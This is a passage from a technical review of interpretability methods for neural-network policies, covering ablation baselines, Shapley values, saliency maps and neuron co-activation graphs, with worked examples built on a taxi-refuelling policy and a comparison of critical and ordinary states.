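Zero is a natural replacement in a ReLU network, and Lundstrom and colleagues use it because an activation of zero indicates that the neuron's feature is absent. Other researchers prefer the neuron's mean activation over a set of states. For n1, the mean over all 11 fuel levels is (3 + 2 + 1)/11 = 6/11, and using it instead of zero completely changes the result.

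| Change to the policy | Fuel 0 | Fuel 1 | Fuel 2 | Fuel 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | refuel | refuel | refuel | drive |
| n2 = 0 | refuel | refuel | refuel | drive |
| n1 = 0 | drive | drive | drive | drive |
| n1 = 6/11 | drive | drive | refuel | refuel |
| n1 = 3 | refuel | refuel | refuel | refuel |

Zeroing n1 changes the action in three states. Replacing it with its mean changes the action in ten, and the policy now refuels in all the ordinary states and drives when the tank is empty. It refuels in ordinary states because the refuel score becomes 10 × 6/11 ≈ 5.5, just above the drive score of 5. If the tank held 12 units, the mean would be 6/13, the refuel score would be about 4.6, and the policy would drive everywhere. The result of replacing n1 with its mean therefore depends on the size of the tank, which is unrelated to what n1 does.

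Researchers who study language models usually expect the opposite. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero as the more aggressive replacement, since it can put later parts of the network in conditions that never occurred in training, whereas a mean carries information common to many inputs. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) explain that a replacement deletes the information the component carried, which is the effect the experiment is meant to measure, but may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Setting n1 to 6/11 on a full tank is an example, because the rest of the network processes that value as a faint low-fuel signal.

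Their remedy, optimal ablation, is to search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of c that minimises the average loss when aᵢ = c

The loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original. Any other constant deletes the same information as the optimal one, so any extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which it has to supply the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacement with zeros and 33% as much as replacement with means. By this account, most of the importance that the usual methods measured was an effect of the replacement values.

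If the loss is the share of states where the action changes, zero is an optimal constant for the refuelling policy. Replacing the neuron's activation with zero changes three of the 11 actions, while replacing it with the mean changes ten, so seven of those ten changes are spoofing.

The result also depends on which states are included in the average. If a researcher studies only the critical states, with fuel of 2 or less, the best constant replacement for n1 is 3. The policy then still refuels in all three states, so the measured importance of n1 is zero. This happens because n1 distinguishes low fuel from high fuel, and all the critical states have low fuel. An experiment that uses only critical states, with replacements tuned to those states, can therefore miss the neuron that detects them.

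### Copies and the Shapley value

Trained networks often carry the same signal more than once. If the policy also contains an exact copy of the pair n1 and n2, the refuel score at low fuel is 20. Removing either pair lowers the score to 10, which is still above 5, so no action changes. If both pairs are removed, the taxi never refuels.

Removing one copy of n1 does more harm than removing a whole pair, which is harmless. Both copies of n2 still subtract, so the refuel score on an empty tank is 10(3 − 2 − 2) = −10. The policy then drives at fuel 0 and 1, which strands the taxi.

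The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, was designed for sharing credit among players who depend on one another. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S work normally. With n neurons in total, the value of neuron i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. Equivalently, switch the neurons on in random order and average the gain at the moment neuron i comes on.

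Let V be 1 if the policy refuels in all three low-fuel states and 0 otherwise. If each pair is treated as a single player, the first pair switched on adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each pair gets ½ when averaged over both orders. If the four neurons are separate players, each copy of n1 gets 2/3 and each copy of n2 gets −1/6, because in some orders switching on the second copy of n2 stops the policy from refuelling.

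*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied the Shapley value to neurons. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing performance that gives nothing to a neuron with no effect, treats interchangeable neurons alike and adds up correctly across performance measures. In the paper, "zeroing out" a neuron means fixing it at its mean output, and this choice affects the result. For the original two-neuron policy, if V is the share of the 11 states with the right action, n1 gets 3/11 and n2 gets 0 when the replacement outputs are zeros. When they are means, n1 gets 13/22 and n2 gets −7/22, which makes n2 look harmful even though it never affects an action.

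The exact calculation requires testing every subset of neurons, and a network with 2,048 neurons has more than 10⁶⁰⁰ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead turn neurons off in randomly sampled orders, stop evaluating an order once so many neurons are off that the network no longer works, and take further samples only for neurons that might belong to the top group. They tested this method on Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (groups of neurons that share weights). Removing the ten highest-ranked filters cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

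The value is of limited use for safety work because it doesn't show whether the taxi would still work if it lost one neuron. Two neurons that duplicate each other get ½ each, but so do two neurons that are both indispensable, because in the second case whichever is switched on last adds the whole gain.

### How well the methods agree on large networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with the effect of removing filters from an image classifier with 5,484 filters. On 100 images, the correlation with this effect was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for a score that averages the gradient alone, and 0.07 for activation. They caution that removing filters one at a time is almost the same calculation as activation times gradient, so the test favours that score. This bias does less to explain the low correlation for activation. Removing an average of 3.7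 high-conductance filters changed the classifier's prediction.

Rankings are less useful when importance is spread across many neurons. Lundstrom and colleagues removed neurons from an image classifier in order of conductance. In a convolutional layer, starting with the highest-ranked neurons quickly destroyed accuracy. In a fully connected layer near the output, the order made little difference, probably because importance was spread evenly over the layer. The same may be true of the taxi networks, which consist of fully connected layers, though they choose among six actions instead of a thousand image categories.

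More recent evidence from language models casts doubt on attribution scores for single neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two attribution methods, one based on integrated gradients and one on relevance propagation, on five models and six tasks. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The sets of neurons they identified as important for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, on a scale where identical sets score 1.

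The important neurons also changed from one example to the next. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each example and measured what fraction of them recurred in at least half of the task's examples. The median was about 4%. Even so, removing the recurring neurons reduced performance on that task far more than on other tasks. Policies are much smaller than language models and may behave differently, but a difference between the top neurons in one critical state and one ordinary state means little until someone has measured how much the top neurons vary between two critical states.

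### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Most attributions for reinforcement learning agents are for pixels. A saliency map colours each part of a game screen by how much it contributes to the agent's output, often using the same formulas. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) warned early on about what people read into such maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. In 40 of the claims, researchers inferred from the map what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with any further experiment.

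Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims on agents trained with A2C, which, like PPO, adjusts action probabilities directly. They used versions of two Atari games whose state they could edit. In Breakout, players often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and a bright patch on the tunnel suggests the agent is aiming at it. If so, the patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. The patch faded when the bricks moved left and grew brighter when they moved right, so its brightness depended on the tunnel's location.

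In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was almost as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These interventions reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed, and the correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency map therefore did not show how the score affected the agent.

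The remaining test comes closest to comparing dangerous and ordinary moments. To human observers, enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent watches for danger. Across 1,000 frames, however, an enemy's distance was at best weakly related to its saliency, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect. These experiments covered two games and one training method, so they can't show that saliency maps are misleading in general, but they do show how easily people can accept a plausible explanation about danger that hasn't been tested.

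Research on image classifiers has raised similar doubts. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that some saliency methods' results barely change when a model's parameters change, and that several methods did about as well as a random ranking when researchers removed the highlighted features and retrained the model. It adds that the results of such tests depend on what replaces the removed pixels, which is similar to the problem with the 6/11.

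Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, answer the warning by turning the maps into numbers and pairing them with experiments on behaviour. Their method passes through the neurons of the last hidden layer, which has 512 of them, and uses relevance propagation twice:

1. Starting from the output, propagate relevance back to the last hidden layer. Keep the smallest set of neurons that holds at least 90% of it.
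2. For each neuron k in that set, give k a relevance of 1 and every other neuron in the layer 0, and propagate back to the pixels.
3. Add up the pixel relevance inside each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and weight it by the neuron's relevance from step 1.

The share of object o, averaged over a set X of screens, is

h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where Rₖ(x) comes from the first pass and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) from the second. Beylier and colleagues calculated these shares throughout training for ten agents per algorithm. In Breakout, agents trained with two forms of deep Q-learning ended with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks, against about 20% for agents trained with PPO or A2C. Changing the colour of the bricks then cost the deep Q-learning agents nearly all of their score and left the others almost unaffected. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display harmed nobody.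 Three other saliency methods reproduced the difference in brick shares.

This is much better support than most of the 46 claims had, because the map led to a prediction that could have failed. The experiment supports the modest claim that these agents rely on how the bricks look. Recolouring the wall doesn't change its tunnels, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent aims at them.

The first pass gives each neuron a relevance in each state, which is the kind of number needed to compare critical and ordinary states. However, the published shares are summed over the neurons. The 50 screens in each set were also chosen because every object was visible and none overlapped, so a screen on which a ghost touches Ms. Pacman would presumably not qualify. For the Atari games, Beylier and colleagues also used the propagation rule that keeps only positive contributions, so a neuron like n2 would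 get no relevance.

### Policies with known rules

Disagreements between methods are hard to settle on a trained network because nobody knows the right answer. The refuelling policy has one because its weights implement a rule chosen in advance. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, describes how to write such rules into larger ReLU networks. For a whole-number feature f and a constant c, two neurons make a step:

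max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c) = 1 if f ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

The pair n1 and n2 is the mirror image of this, a step that equals 1 when fuel is at most 2. A neuron in the next layer can combine several steps g₁, …, gₘ into a condition that requires all of them:

max(0, g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1))

A rule such as "if f₁ ≥ 3 and f₂ ≥ 2, choose action a" therefore requires four neurons in one layer, one neuron in the next, and a large weight from that neuron to the action's score.

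Gross had two language models write all the weights of small policy networks in this way, without any training, and checked the resulting policies with the model checker Storm. In all 18 runs on three environments, including the taxi, the policy reached the highest possible probability of success. The language models also wrote notes on what the neurons compute. Gross suggests disabling a neuron described in these notes and running Storm again to find out which safety properties depend on it.

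Gross doesn't propose these networks as tests of attribution methods, but they seem well suited to it. Suppose the taxi should refuel only if fuel is low and a passenger is on board. Let g be the low-fuel step and p the passenger signal, each 0 or 1, and let the refuel score be 10 · max(0, g + p − 1). Compare this with a policy that has two copies of the low-fuel step and a refuel score of 10(g + g′). The drive score is 5 in both. When all the signals are 1, the contributions of each signal to the margin are:

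| Policy | Margin | Activation × gradient | Zero ablation | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Action without one signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | refuel |
| Both signals required | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | drive |

Activation times gradient gives 10 both to a signal that the policy can do without and to one that it can't. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the indispensable signal the smaller number, because they split the gain between two signals that are both required to produce it. Comparing either activation times gradient or ablation with the margin predicts the action in each row, since 10 is less than 15 but more than 5. Ablation actually removes the signal, while the gradient is right here only because the refuel score falls linearly as one signal goes from 1 to 0.

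The answers in such a test should come from the weights and the model checker, not from the language model's notes. One of the networks in Gross's study chose the intended action in only 7 of the 15 states that the language model that wrote it had listed as checks. The choice of states also matters, because an attribution averaged over all states would mostly describe decisions that don't affect whether the taxi succeeds. Two of the written taxi networks picked an optimal action in just 39% of the taxi model's states and still finished both jobs with probability 1, since their mistakes were in states that made no difference to the outcome.

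Written rules are also tidier than anything training is likely to produce. If a method fails on five neurons with a known rule, there is little reason to trust it on 2,048 neurons whose rule is unknown, but a method that passes the small test may still fail on the larger network. Harder tests could include redundant copies of a rule, neurons that track the fuel level but have outgoing weights of zero, and pairs like n1 and n2, where removing one neuron does more damage than removing both.

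## How neuron co-activation graphs are built and read

A co-activation graph records which neurons rise and fall together over a set of states, whereas attribution scores each neuron separately. Each neuron is a node, and the edge between two nodes is weighted by the correlation between their activations. A researcher can build the graph by running the network and recording its activations, without choosing a baseline or a pair of actions to compare.

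The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers link brain regions whose signals vary together. *Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis* (Horta and Mileo, 2019) brought it to artificial networks. *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* (Horta, Tiddi and colleagues, 2021) defined it formally and tested it on larger image classifiers. *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models* (Weil, Horta and colleagues, 2025) extended it to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Gross and Spieker adapted it to reinforcement learning policies.

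### From labelled images to labelled states

Horta and colleagues run a trained classifier on test images and record one activation per neuron for each image. For every pair of neurons, they compute Spearman's correlation, which replaces the activations with their ranks and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. They chose it because they did not expect neurons to be linearly related. If one neuron's activations on four images are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another's are 1, 2, 3 and 100, Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is 0.79. Each correlation becomes the weight of the edge between the two neurons, and they delete every edge with a weight below 0.3.

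The output neurons, one per class, are also nodes, so an algorithm that sorts the nodes into communities also sorts the classes. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the graph had 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, linking about 2% of all possible pairs. The algorithm put the four vehicle classes in one community, deer, dogs and horses in another, and frogs, birds and cats in a third.

An image collection comes with class labels, but the states of a policy don't, so researchers have to add them. The procedure of Gross and Spieker has eight steps:

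1. Build the induced Markov chain and collect the states that belong to a verified safety property.
2. Label the states, either as a whole set by the property or one by one as critical or ordinary.
3. Run the policy network on every state and record the activations.
4. For each label, correlate every pair of neurons over the states with that label. A network with 2,048 neurons has 2,096,128 pairs.
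5. Build one graph per label from these correlations.
6. Rank the neurons in each graph with PageRank.
7. Sort the neurons of each graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm.
8. Compare the rankings and communities across labels.

Input features count as neurons in the graph, so the ranking also shows which features are best connected. If no formal model of the environment exists, researchers can collect states by running the policy, but then no model checker has verified the property.

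Gross and Spieker don't specify which correlation coefficient they use, whether they delete weak edges, or what they do with neurons that never activate. All three choices can change the ranking and the communities.

### What a high PageRank means

PageRank was devised to rank web pages by the links between them. For neuron i in a graph of N neurons it is

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · PR(j)/kⱼ

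where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j, and kⱼ, the weighted degree of j, is the sum of the weights of all its edges. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. A computer starts with equal values and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing. The result is the share of time that a random walker would spend at each neuron if, at every step, it followed an edge with probability 0.85, favouring heavy edges, and otherwise jumped to a neuron chosen at random.

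A high PageRank therefore means that a neuron is correlated with other well-correlated neurons. In a densely connected graph, the ranking is usually close to a ranking by weighted degree, and with d = 1 the two would be identical. They can differ after a threshold has removed edges from the graph. Suppose eight neurons form two separate groups of four. In the first group, every pair has a weight of 0.9. In the second, a central neuron has a weight of 0.3 with each of its three neighbours, which are not connected to each other. The central neuron has a weighted degree of 0.9 and a PageRank of 0.24, while each neuron in the first group has a weighted degree of 2.7 and a PageRank of only 0.125. Each neighbour of the central neuron passes on its whole score to it, because the formula divides by kⱼ, which cancels the effect of the low weight.

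PageRank does not measure a neuron's effect on the action. For example, we can add a third neuron, n3 = max(0, 4 − f), with all outgoing weights set to zero, to the refuelling policy from the previous section, which has n1 = max(0, 3 − f) and n2 = max(0, 2 − f). Over the 11 fuel levels, Pearson's correlation is 0.95 between n1 and n2, 0.97 between n1 and n3, and 0.88 between n2 and n3. The PageRanks in this three-neuron graph are 0.341 for n1, 0.331 for n3 and 0.328 for n2. So n3, which has no effect on the action, ranks above n2, which lowers the refuel score by up to 20 points.

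Horta and colleagues tested whether the ranking is still useful. They removed neurons one at a time from three image classifiers, starting with the highest or lowest PageRank. Accuracy fell sharply when they started at the top and stayed stable for much longer when they started at the bottom. Ranking by weighted degree worked less well. On photographs of clothing, removing high-degree neurons did less damage than removing low-degree ones. The PageRank result is encouraging, but neurons that never activate may explain part of it. They correlate with nothing, so they rank last, and removing them does no harm.

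### Modularity and the Louvain algorithm

Modularity measures how far the edge weight inside communities exceeds what the neurons' weighted degrees alone would lead one to expect:

Mod = (1/2m) · Σᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) · δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here 2m is the sum of all weighted degrees, and δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if neurons i and j belong to the same community and 0 otherwise. The sum over i and j counts each pair twice and includes each neuron paired with itself, with an edge weight of zero. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the null model, the expected weight between i and j if connections were random but each neuron kept its weighted degree.

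If four neurons form two pairs, with a weight of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between neurons from different pairs, each neuron has a weighted degree of 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the degrees sum to 2m = 4.4. The weight within the pairs, counted twice, is 3.6. The expected weight under the null model is 2.2²/4.4 = 1.1 for each pair, or 2.2 in total. Therefore, Mod = (3.6 − 2.2)/4.4 ≈ 0.318.

| Weight inside pairs | Weight between pairs | Share of weight inside | Mod |
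|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 0.318 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 60% | 0.100 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 82% | 0.318 |

Raising the weight between the pairs to 0.3 lowers the modularity to 0.10, although the neurons are more strongly correlated overall. Halving every weight leaves the modularity unchanged. Modularity depends on how the weight is distributed, so a higher value in critical states would not show that neurons interact more strongly there. It also depends on the number of communities. If c equally large communities have no edges between them, Mod is 1 − 1/c, which is 0.5 for two communities and 0.9 for ten.

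Trying every way of dividing 2,048 neurons into communities is impossible. The Louvain algorithm, named after the Belgian university where its inventors worked, improves a division by small moves. At first, every neuron is a community of its own. The algorithm goes through the neurons and calculates, for each one, how much modularity would change if it joined the community of one of its neighbours. For a neuron i that is still alone, joining community C changes modularity by

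ΔMod = w(i, C)/m − kᵢK/(2m²)

where w(i, C) is the total weight between i and the members of C, and K is the sum of their weighted degrees. The neuron makes the move with the largest gain, or stays put if no move has a gain. When no single move helps any more, the algorithm merges each community into one large node, adds up the edge weights between them, and repeats the procedure with these nodes.

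In the four-neuron example, modularity starts at −0.25. For the first neuron, joining its partner adds 0.284, while joining a neuron from the other pair would subtract 0.080. Once both pairs have formed, modularity is −0.25 + 2 × 0.284 = 0.318. Merging the two pairs would lower it to zero, so the algorithm stops.

The resulting communities are groups of neurons with correlated activity. Gross and Spieker call them functional modules, but the neurons in a community do not necessarily perform a separate function or even connect to each other. For example, two neurons in the same layer of a feed-forward network have no weight between them, yet their activity can correlate perfectly because both receive the same inputs.

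### Neurons that never change

In the refuelling policy, neurons n1 and n2 have a correlation of exactly 1 over the three critical states (fuel of 2 or less). Over the eight ordinary states, both neurons stay at zero, so their correlation is undefined and whoever builds the graph has to decide how it should represent the pair.

Dropping constant neurons gives the two labels different sets of nodes. Communities can then be compared only on neurons that vary under both labels, which excludes n1 and n2, the neurons that behave differently. Setting undefined correlations to zero keeps constant neurons as isolated nodes. Each gets the lowest possible PageRank, (1 − d)/N, and forms its own community, so a neuron that falls silent counts as having left its community. Setting the correlation of two constant neurons to 1, because they always agree, makes this policy's critical and ordinary graphs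 identical. In a large network, this choice would also join all the silent neurons into one perfectly correlated community.

A more serious problem with building a separate graph for each label is that the graphs can miss neurons that distinguish the labels. Suppose the next layer of the policy contains the neuron max(0, n1 − n2). Its activation is 1 in every critical state and 0 in every ordinary state, so it detects critical states perfectly. But because its activation is constant within each label, its correlations are undefined in both graphs. A single graph over all 11 states would include it, with a correlation of 0.90 with n1. Horta and colleagues avoid this problem by putting all their classes into one graph.

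Neurons that are almost always inactive can also produce misleading correlations. Two neurons that are active only in the same single state have a correlation of 1, whatever they compute. Such coincidences are more common when the set of states is small. In tanh networks, a neuron that varies by only a thousandth can correlate perfectly with one that varies over the whole range, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the variation.

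Other definitions of the graph avoid some of these difficulties. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) uses cosine similarity, Σab/√(Σa² · Σb²), and draws edges between the 7.5% most similar pairs of neurons. This measure works for a neuron that is constantly active but is still undefined for one that is constantly silent. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) includes only the neurons with the highest average activation for each class and weights each edge by how often its two neurons are active together. Persistently silent neurons are therefore unlikely to enter the graph. However, the selection depends on raw activations, which depend on how the weights are scaled.

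### Negative correlations and thresholds

About half of the correlations between unrelated neurons are negative, and the usual modularity formula doesn't work with negative weights. Suppose the weight inside the two pairs is still 0.9, but neurons from different pairs have a correlation of −0.5. This makes the pairs easier to tell apart, but each neuron now has a weighted degree of 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1, the total 2m is −0.4, and the formula gives Mod = −9.5, far outside its normal range of −1 to 1.

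*Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023), a review of such graphs in many fields, describes the usual ways to handle negative edges. One is to delete them, as the threshold of Horta and colleagues does. In this example, that raises the modularity of the two pairs to 0.5, the maximum for two communities. Another is to use absolute values, which makes the weight between the pairs 0.5 and lowers their modularity to −0.03. Putting all four neurons into one community gives a higher modularity, zero, so the algorithm would merge the pairs.

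Whether to take absolute values or delete negative edges depends on the question. A neuron that computes max(0, f − 2) is active exactly when n1 is not, and their correlation over all 11 fuel levels is −0.65. Taking absolute values links the two neurons because both carry information about fuel, while deleting negative edges leaves them unlinked because they are never active together. Someone looking for neurons that work in dangerous states would probably prefer to delete negative edges, which keeps these two apart.

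Another option is to calculate modularity separately for the positive and negative edges and subtract one from the other. Masuda and colleagues object that this treats the two kinds of edge as independent, although in a correlation matrix they depend on each other. If a neuron correlates strongly with two others, that limits the possible correlation between those two.

Thresholds can have a large effect too. With a threshold of 0.3, lowering the weight between the two pairs from 0.30 to 0.29 deletes those edges and raises modularity from 0.10 to 0.5. Horta and colleagues chose 0.3 by trial to get a sparse but connected graph, and they acknowledge that both the ranking and the communities depend on this choice. A fixed threshold also leaves different numbers of edges in the critical and ordinary graphs. Keeping the same share of edges in each would remove this difference, but Masuda and colleagues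 point out that it lets weaker, less reliable edges into whichever graph has lower correlations overall.

No correlation threshold reliably separates direct from indirect relationships. If two neurons each have a correlation of 0.9 with the fuel level, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62, even if neither affects the other. Partial correlation is meant to solve this by measuring what two neurons still share after subtracting the influence of all the others. Its standard form requires at least as many states as neurons, so it can't be used for the taxi policy, which has far fewer reachable states than its network has neurons.

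### Small groups disappear in large graphs

Modularity can miss small communities, a weakness known as the resolution limit. Merging communities A and B raises modularity if the weight between them is greater than K_A · K_B/2m, where K_A and K_B are the sums of their weighted degrees. The larger the total weight of the graph, the lower this bar becomes. The effect already appears if we place several copies of the four-neuron graph side by side, with no edges between the copies:

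| Copies | Mod with every pair separate | Mod with each group of four merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.568 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.652 | 0.667 |

With three copies, merging the pairs gives the higher score, even though nothing about the original four neurons has changed. In a 2,048-neuron network, a few neurons that respond to low fuel could be merged into a larger community in the same way.

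Some versions of modularity multiply the null model by a resolution parameter γ. With three copies and γ = 1.2, the pairs stay separate again. Software packages differ in whether raising this setting makes communities smaller or larger. In the package Horta and colleagues used, raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 produced larger communities and merged the two groups of animals. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, note that researchers originally introduced the parameter without a theoretical basis and justified it by its plausible results.

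### Many good divisions, and communities in graphs without any

Other divisions of a graph may score almost as high as the one with the highest modularity. For example, a graph made of three copies of the four-neuron graph has eight divisions with scores between 0.652 and 0.667, because each copy can be merged or split independently. Horta and colleagues reported a modularity of 0.489 for both the two-community and three-community divisions of the CIFAR-10 graph. They ran the Louvain algorithm ten times at the default setting and got the same three communities every time. This shows that the algorithm's result was stable, but not that three communities fit the data better than two.

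When repeated runs disagree, researchers can combine them into a consensus. *SpikeTrainCommunitiesToolBox*, a software package by the GitHub user mdhumphries for finding groups of biological neurons that fire together, includes this technique. Its documentation describes a dramatic gain in reliability.

A positive modularity is not evidence of communities either. Putting all neurons into one community always scores zero, so the best division can never score less, and almost any irregularity in the weights raises its score. For example, a ring of 12 neurons has no natural groups if each neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with its two neighbours and zero with the rest, because every neuron is in the same position. Yet cutting the ring into three arcs of four neurons, or four arcs of three, gives a modularity of 0.417, higher than the score for the two real pairs. Counting the different places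 to cut, seven divisions tie for the highest score.

Researchers compare the best modularity in their data with the best modularity in randomised data. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) reports this test on five real data sets. The best modularity was not significant in any of them when the null model allowed for noise and a trend common to all signals.

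### Null models for correlations

The usual null model, kᵢkⱼ/2m, was designed for networks such as friendships, where one link can exist regardless of most others. MacMahon and Garlaschelli worked out what it means for correlations. If the correlation matrix includes each signal's correlation of 1 with itself, and the signals are rescaled to the same variance, then

kᵢkⱼ/2m = r(i, total) · r(j, total)

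where "total" is the sum of all the signals. Two neurons thus count as unusually close only if their correlation exceeds the product of their correlations with the network's total activity. For unrelated neurons, the expected correlation should simply be zero.

The error is harmless if all communities are the same size, because it shifts every pair by the same amount, but it distorts the result if their sizes differ. Suppose one group of 90 neurons and another of 10 are each perfectly correlated internally, and the two groups are unrelated. The null model predicts a correlation of 0.99 inside the large group, 0.01 inside the small one and 0.11 between them. A pair in the large group with a correlation of 0.95 would then count as less correlated than expected, which would be a reason to split the group.

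MacMahon and Garlaschelli replace the null model with one from random matrix theory. They split the correlation matrix into separate patterns of joint variation, each with a strength called its eigenvalue. For N unrelated signals observed L times, the eigenvalues should stay below about

(1 + √(N/L))²

Patterns with eigenvalues below this limit count as noise. If all signals move in the same direction in the strongest pattern, it counts as a common trend, and only the patterns between it and the noise help identify communities. In daily price changes of 445 American shares over 2,500 days, the limit was about 2, and the strongest pattern, market-wide movement, had an eigenvalue of about 175. In a policy network, the common trend might be a feature that most neurons follow, such as the taxi's remaining fuel.

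Such a correction can change which groups researchers find. In a study of the mouse biological clock by Almog and colleagues, described by Masuda and colleagues, the version of modularity based on random matrix theory found two populations of cells, one surrounding the other. Cells were positively correlated within each population and negatively correlated between them, and ordinary modularity failed to separate them. However, MacMahon and Garlaschelli's formula assumes more observations than signals, and most policy graphs have fewer states than neurons. A simpler alternative is to shuffle each neuron's activations among the states, rebuild the graph, and see how high its modularity gets by chance.

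### Comparing graphs from sets of different sizes

Critical states are usually much rarer than ordinary ones, and correlations calculated from fewer states are more likely to be high by chance. Masuda and colleagues give a standard approximation for the sampling error of a correlation. It implies that two unrelated neurons have about a 10% chance of a correlation above 0.3 over 20 states, and about 7 chances in a million over 200 states. A network with 2,048 neurons has roughly 2.1 million pairs, so its graph would have about 210,000 accidental edges with 20 states and 15 with 200. The approximation assumes independent states and normally distributed activations, so the true numbers for a ReLU network will differ, but the smaller set would still produce more accidental edges.

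A model checker can list every state that a policy reaches, so the correlations between neurons are exact for those states rather than estimated from a sample. But if there are only 20 states, two neurons that compute unrelated things can still be strongly correlated, because there are too few situations in which their activations could differ.

Comparing how two graphs divide neurons into communities requires a measure of overlap. Gross and Spieker report overlaps without defining their measure. One common measure is the share of neuron pairs that are together in both divisions or apart in both. Two random divisions into ten equally large communities agree on about 82% of pairs, mostly because most pairs are apart in both. With two communities each, they agree on 50%. Corrected measures subtract this chance agreement.

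To test directly whether critical states are special, a researcher could keep the activations and shuffle the "critical" and "ordinary" labels. With 20 critical and 200 ordinary states, the researcher would repeatedly pick 20 of the 220 states at random, build one graph from these and another from the remaining 200, and record how much the two graphs differ. If the real critical and ordinary graphs differ no more than these random pairs do, the difference could be due to set size alone.

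## Observational studies comparing critical and ordinary states

In a 2025 study of co-activation graphs, Gross and Spieker made the most direct comparison so far of a policy's neurons in critical and ordinary states. They listed the states that a trained taxi policy reaches, split them by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, and built one graph for each group. The communities of neurons in the two graphs overlapped by about 93%, but the graphs differed in modularity and in their top-ranked neuron and input features. Only 22 states counted as critical, against 184 ordinary ones, and this difference in size can produce such differences by itself.

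### Two environments and two policies

In this version of the taxi environment, the first passenger always has the same location and destination. The environment draws each later passenger's location and destination at random from four places. Gross and Spieker trained the policy by deep Q-learning for 72,975 epochs, and it reached an average penalty of 615 over 100 episodes. Their plots show four hidden layers, and the calculations below assume that each has 512 neurons, or 2,048 in all.

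In the other environment, a robot cleans rooms. A state lists the amounts of two kinds of dirt, the battery level, how slippery the floor is and whether the room is blocked. The robot has nine actions: four ways of cleaning one kind of dirt, an all-purpose clean, two ways of charging, moving to the next room and waiting. It earns 20 points for a correct change of room and more for removing heavier dirt. It also earns 10 points each for waiting while the floor is slippery and for starting to charge when the battery is almost empty. The episode ends if the battery runs out, or if the robot collides with another cleaner's work or cleans a room that is already clean. The robot's network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons. After 27,709 epochs of deep Q-learning, its average reward was 67.8.

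For the taxi, a model checker verified that the policy finishes both one job and two jobs with probability 1. The one-job property involves 12 states and the two-job property 206. These sets are complete for the model, so they don't depend on which test drives were recorded. Gross and Spieker then called a two-job state critical if its Q-value gap was at least 100, which gave the 22 critical and 184 ordinary states.

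### The reported results

| Taxi states | Number | Mod | Layer of top neuron | Top-ranked features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | 12 | 0.29 | 1 | fuel, destination (x only), jobs completed |
| Two jobs | 206 | 0.25 | 3 | destination, jobs completed |
| Two jobs, critical | 22 | 0.25 | 4 | destination, passenger on board |
| Two jobs, ordinary | 184 | 0.23 | 3 | destination, taxi's x-coordinate |

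The communities overlapped by about 97% between the one-job and two-job graphs, and by about 93% between the critical and ordinary graphs. Gross and Spieker conclude that largely the same regions of the network process both kinds of state. They read the higher modularity in critical states as "stronger interactions among neurons". Hidden layer 2 was the most relevant on average. They suggest that the decision is mostly complete by that layer, and that the last layer passes it on to the right action.

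Fuel is not among the top features in critical states. This is consistent with labeling states as critical based on Q-values, since the taxi's reward ignores fuel, but it means the comparison provides little evidence about what the network does when the tank is nearly empty.

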